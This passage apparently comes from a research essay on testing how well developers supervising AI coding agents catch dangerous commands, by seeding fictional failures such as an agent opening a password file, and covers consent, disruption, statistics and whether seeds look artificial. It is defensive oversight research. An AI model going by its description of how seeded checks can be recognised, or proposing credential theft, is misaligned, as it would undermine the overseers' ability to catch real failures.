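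Suppose a new prompt raises the hit rate from 50 to 70 percent in the microworld and from 20 to 32 percent at work. The microworld results would then correctly show which prompt is better but not how many failures people miss at work, as with students standing in for experts. Repeating the study with several prompts and kinds of failure would show whether the microworld usually ranks prompts correctly.

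The study would be much less informative about individual developers. Someone who caught three of ten failures might have a true hit rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. An employer who used such a score to decide who may supervise an agent would often choose the wrong people.

### Consent, disruption and recognisable seeds

Anthropic's testers did not know what the researchers were measuring, but they were working in a test environment. Developers at work should know beforehand that some failures will be fictional, what data the researchers will collect, and how to leave the study. They don't need to know when the failures will appear. Evans and colleagues took a similar approach and obtained written consent from all 14 radiologists and approval from the hospital's review board.

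Employees may find it hard to refuse a study that their employer supports. An outside team could keep the individual results and give the company only averages. The study would then differ from threat image projection, in which a low score can have consequences for the screener. The company would also have to protect customers' data in any copy of a project.

Agreeing to take part could make developers more watchful for a while. The researchers could start the seeded failures after a random delay of several weeks and check whether hit rates fall as the study goes on. They should also analyse each developer's first seeded failure separately. If 25 of 100 developers caught their first one, the margin of error would be about 8 or 9 percentage points.

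A seeded failure can also cause real disruption. A developer who thinks an agent has tried to steal passwords may shut down a server, change every password and call the security team. The system should therefore reveal the seed as soon as the developer blocks it, then let the agent continue with the original command. If each blocked seed took ten minutes and developers blocked three of ten, the study would take up 50 hours of their time. The researchers should not insert failures during an emergency or a software release.

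It is less clear when to tell developers about failures they missed. Airport screeners find out immediately, which helps them learn but also reminds them that threats are there. The researchers could wait until the end of the study. Developers who caught a seeded failure would then know that the seeding had started, while the others would not, which is another reason to analyse the first seeded failure separately.

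The most awkward problem is that overseers may learn to recognise the seeds. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threats. The screeners judged that 34 percent looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 65 percent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those in bags. A screener who learns to spot these oddities could score highly without getting better at finding real weapons.

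Seeded commands could have similar flaws. An agent changing the colour of a button has no reason to open a file of passwords, and if researchers change only the approval prompt, the agent's explanation above it may describe a different command. Researchers could avoid both problems by adapting recorded failures to the task and changing the explanation to match. Before the study, they could show other developers a mixture of seeded failures and dangerous commands that agents had really proposed. If the developers could not tell them apart, the seeds would probably be realistic enough.

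Even realistic seeded failures may train people to find only certain kinds, as in the experiments by Becker and colleagues. To test this, the researchers could hold back one kind of failure until the last week, then give it to all the developers, half of whom would have seen no seeded failures before. If the developers who had seen one every week caught the new kind more often, seeding would have made them more watchful in general. If they did better only with kinds they had already seen, their hit rate would be a poor estimate of how many unfamiliar failures get through.
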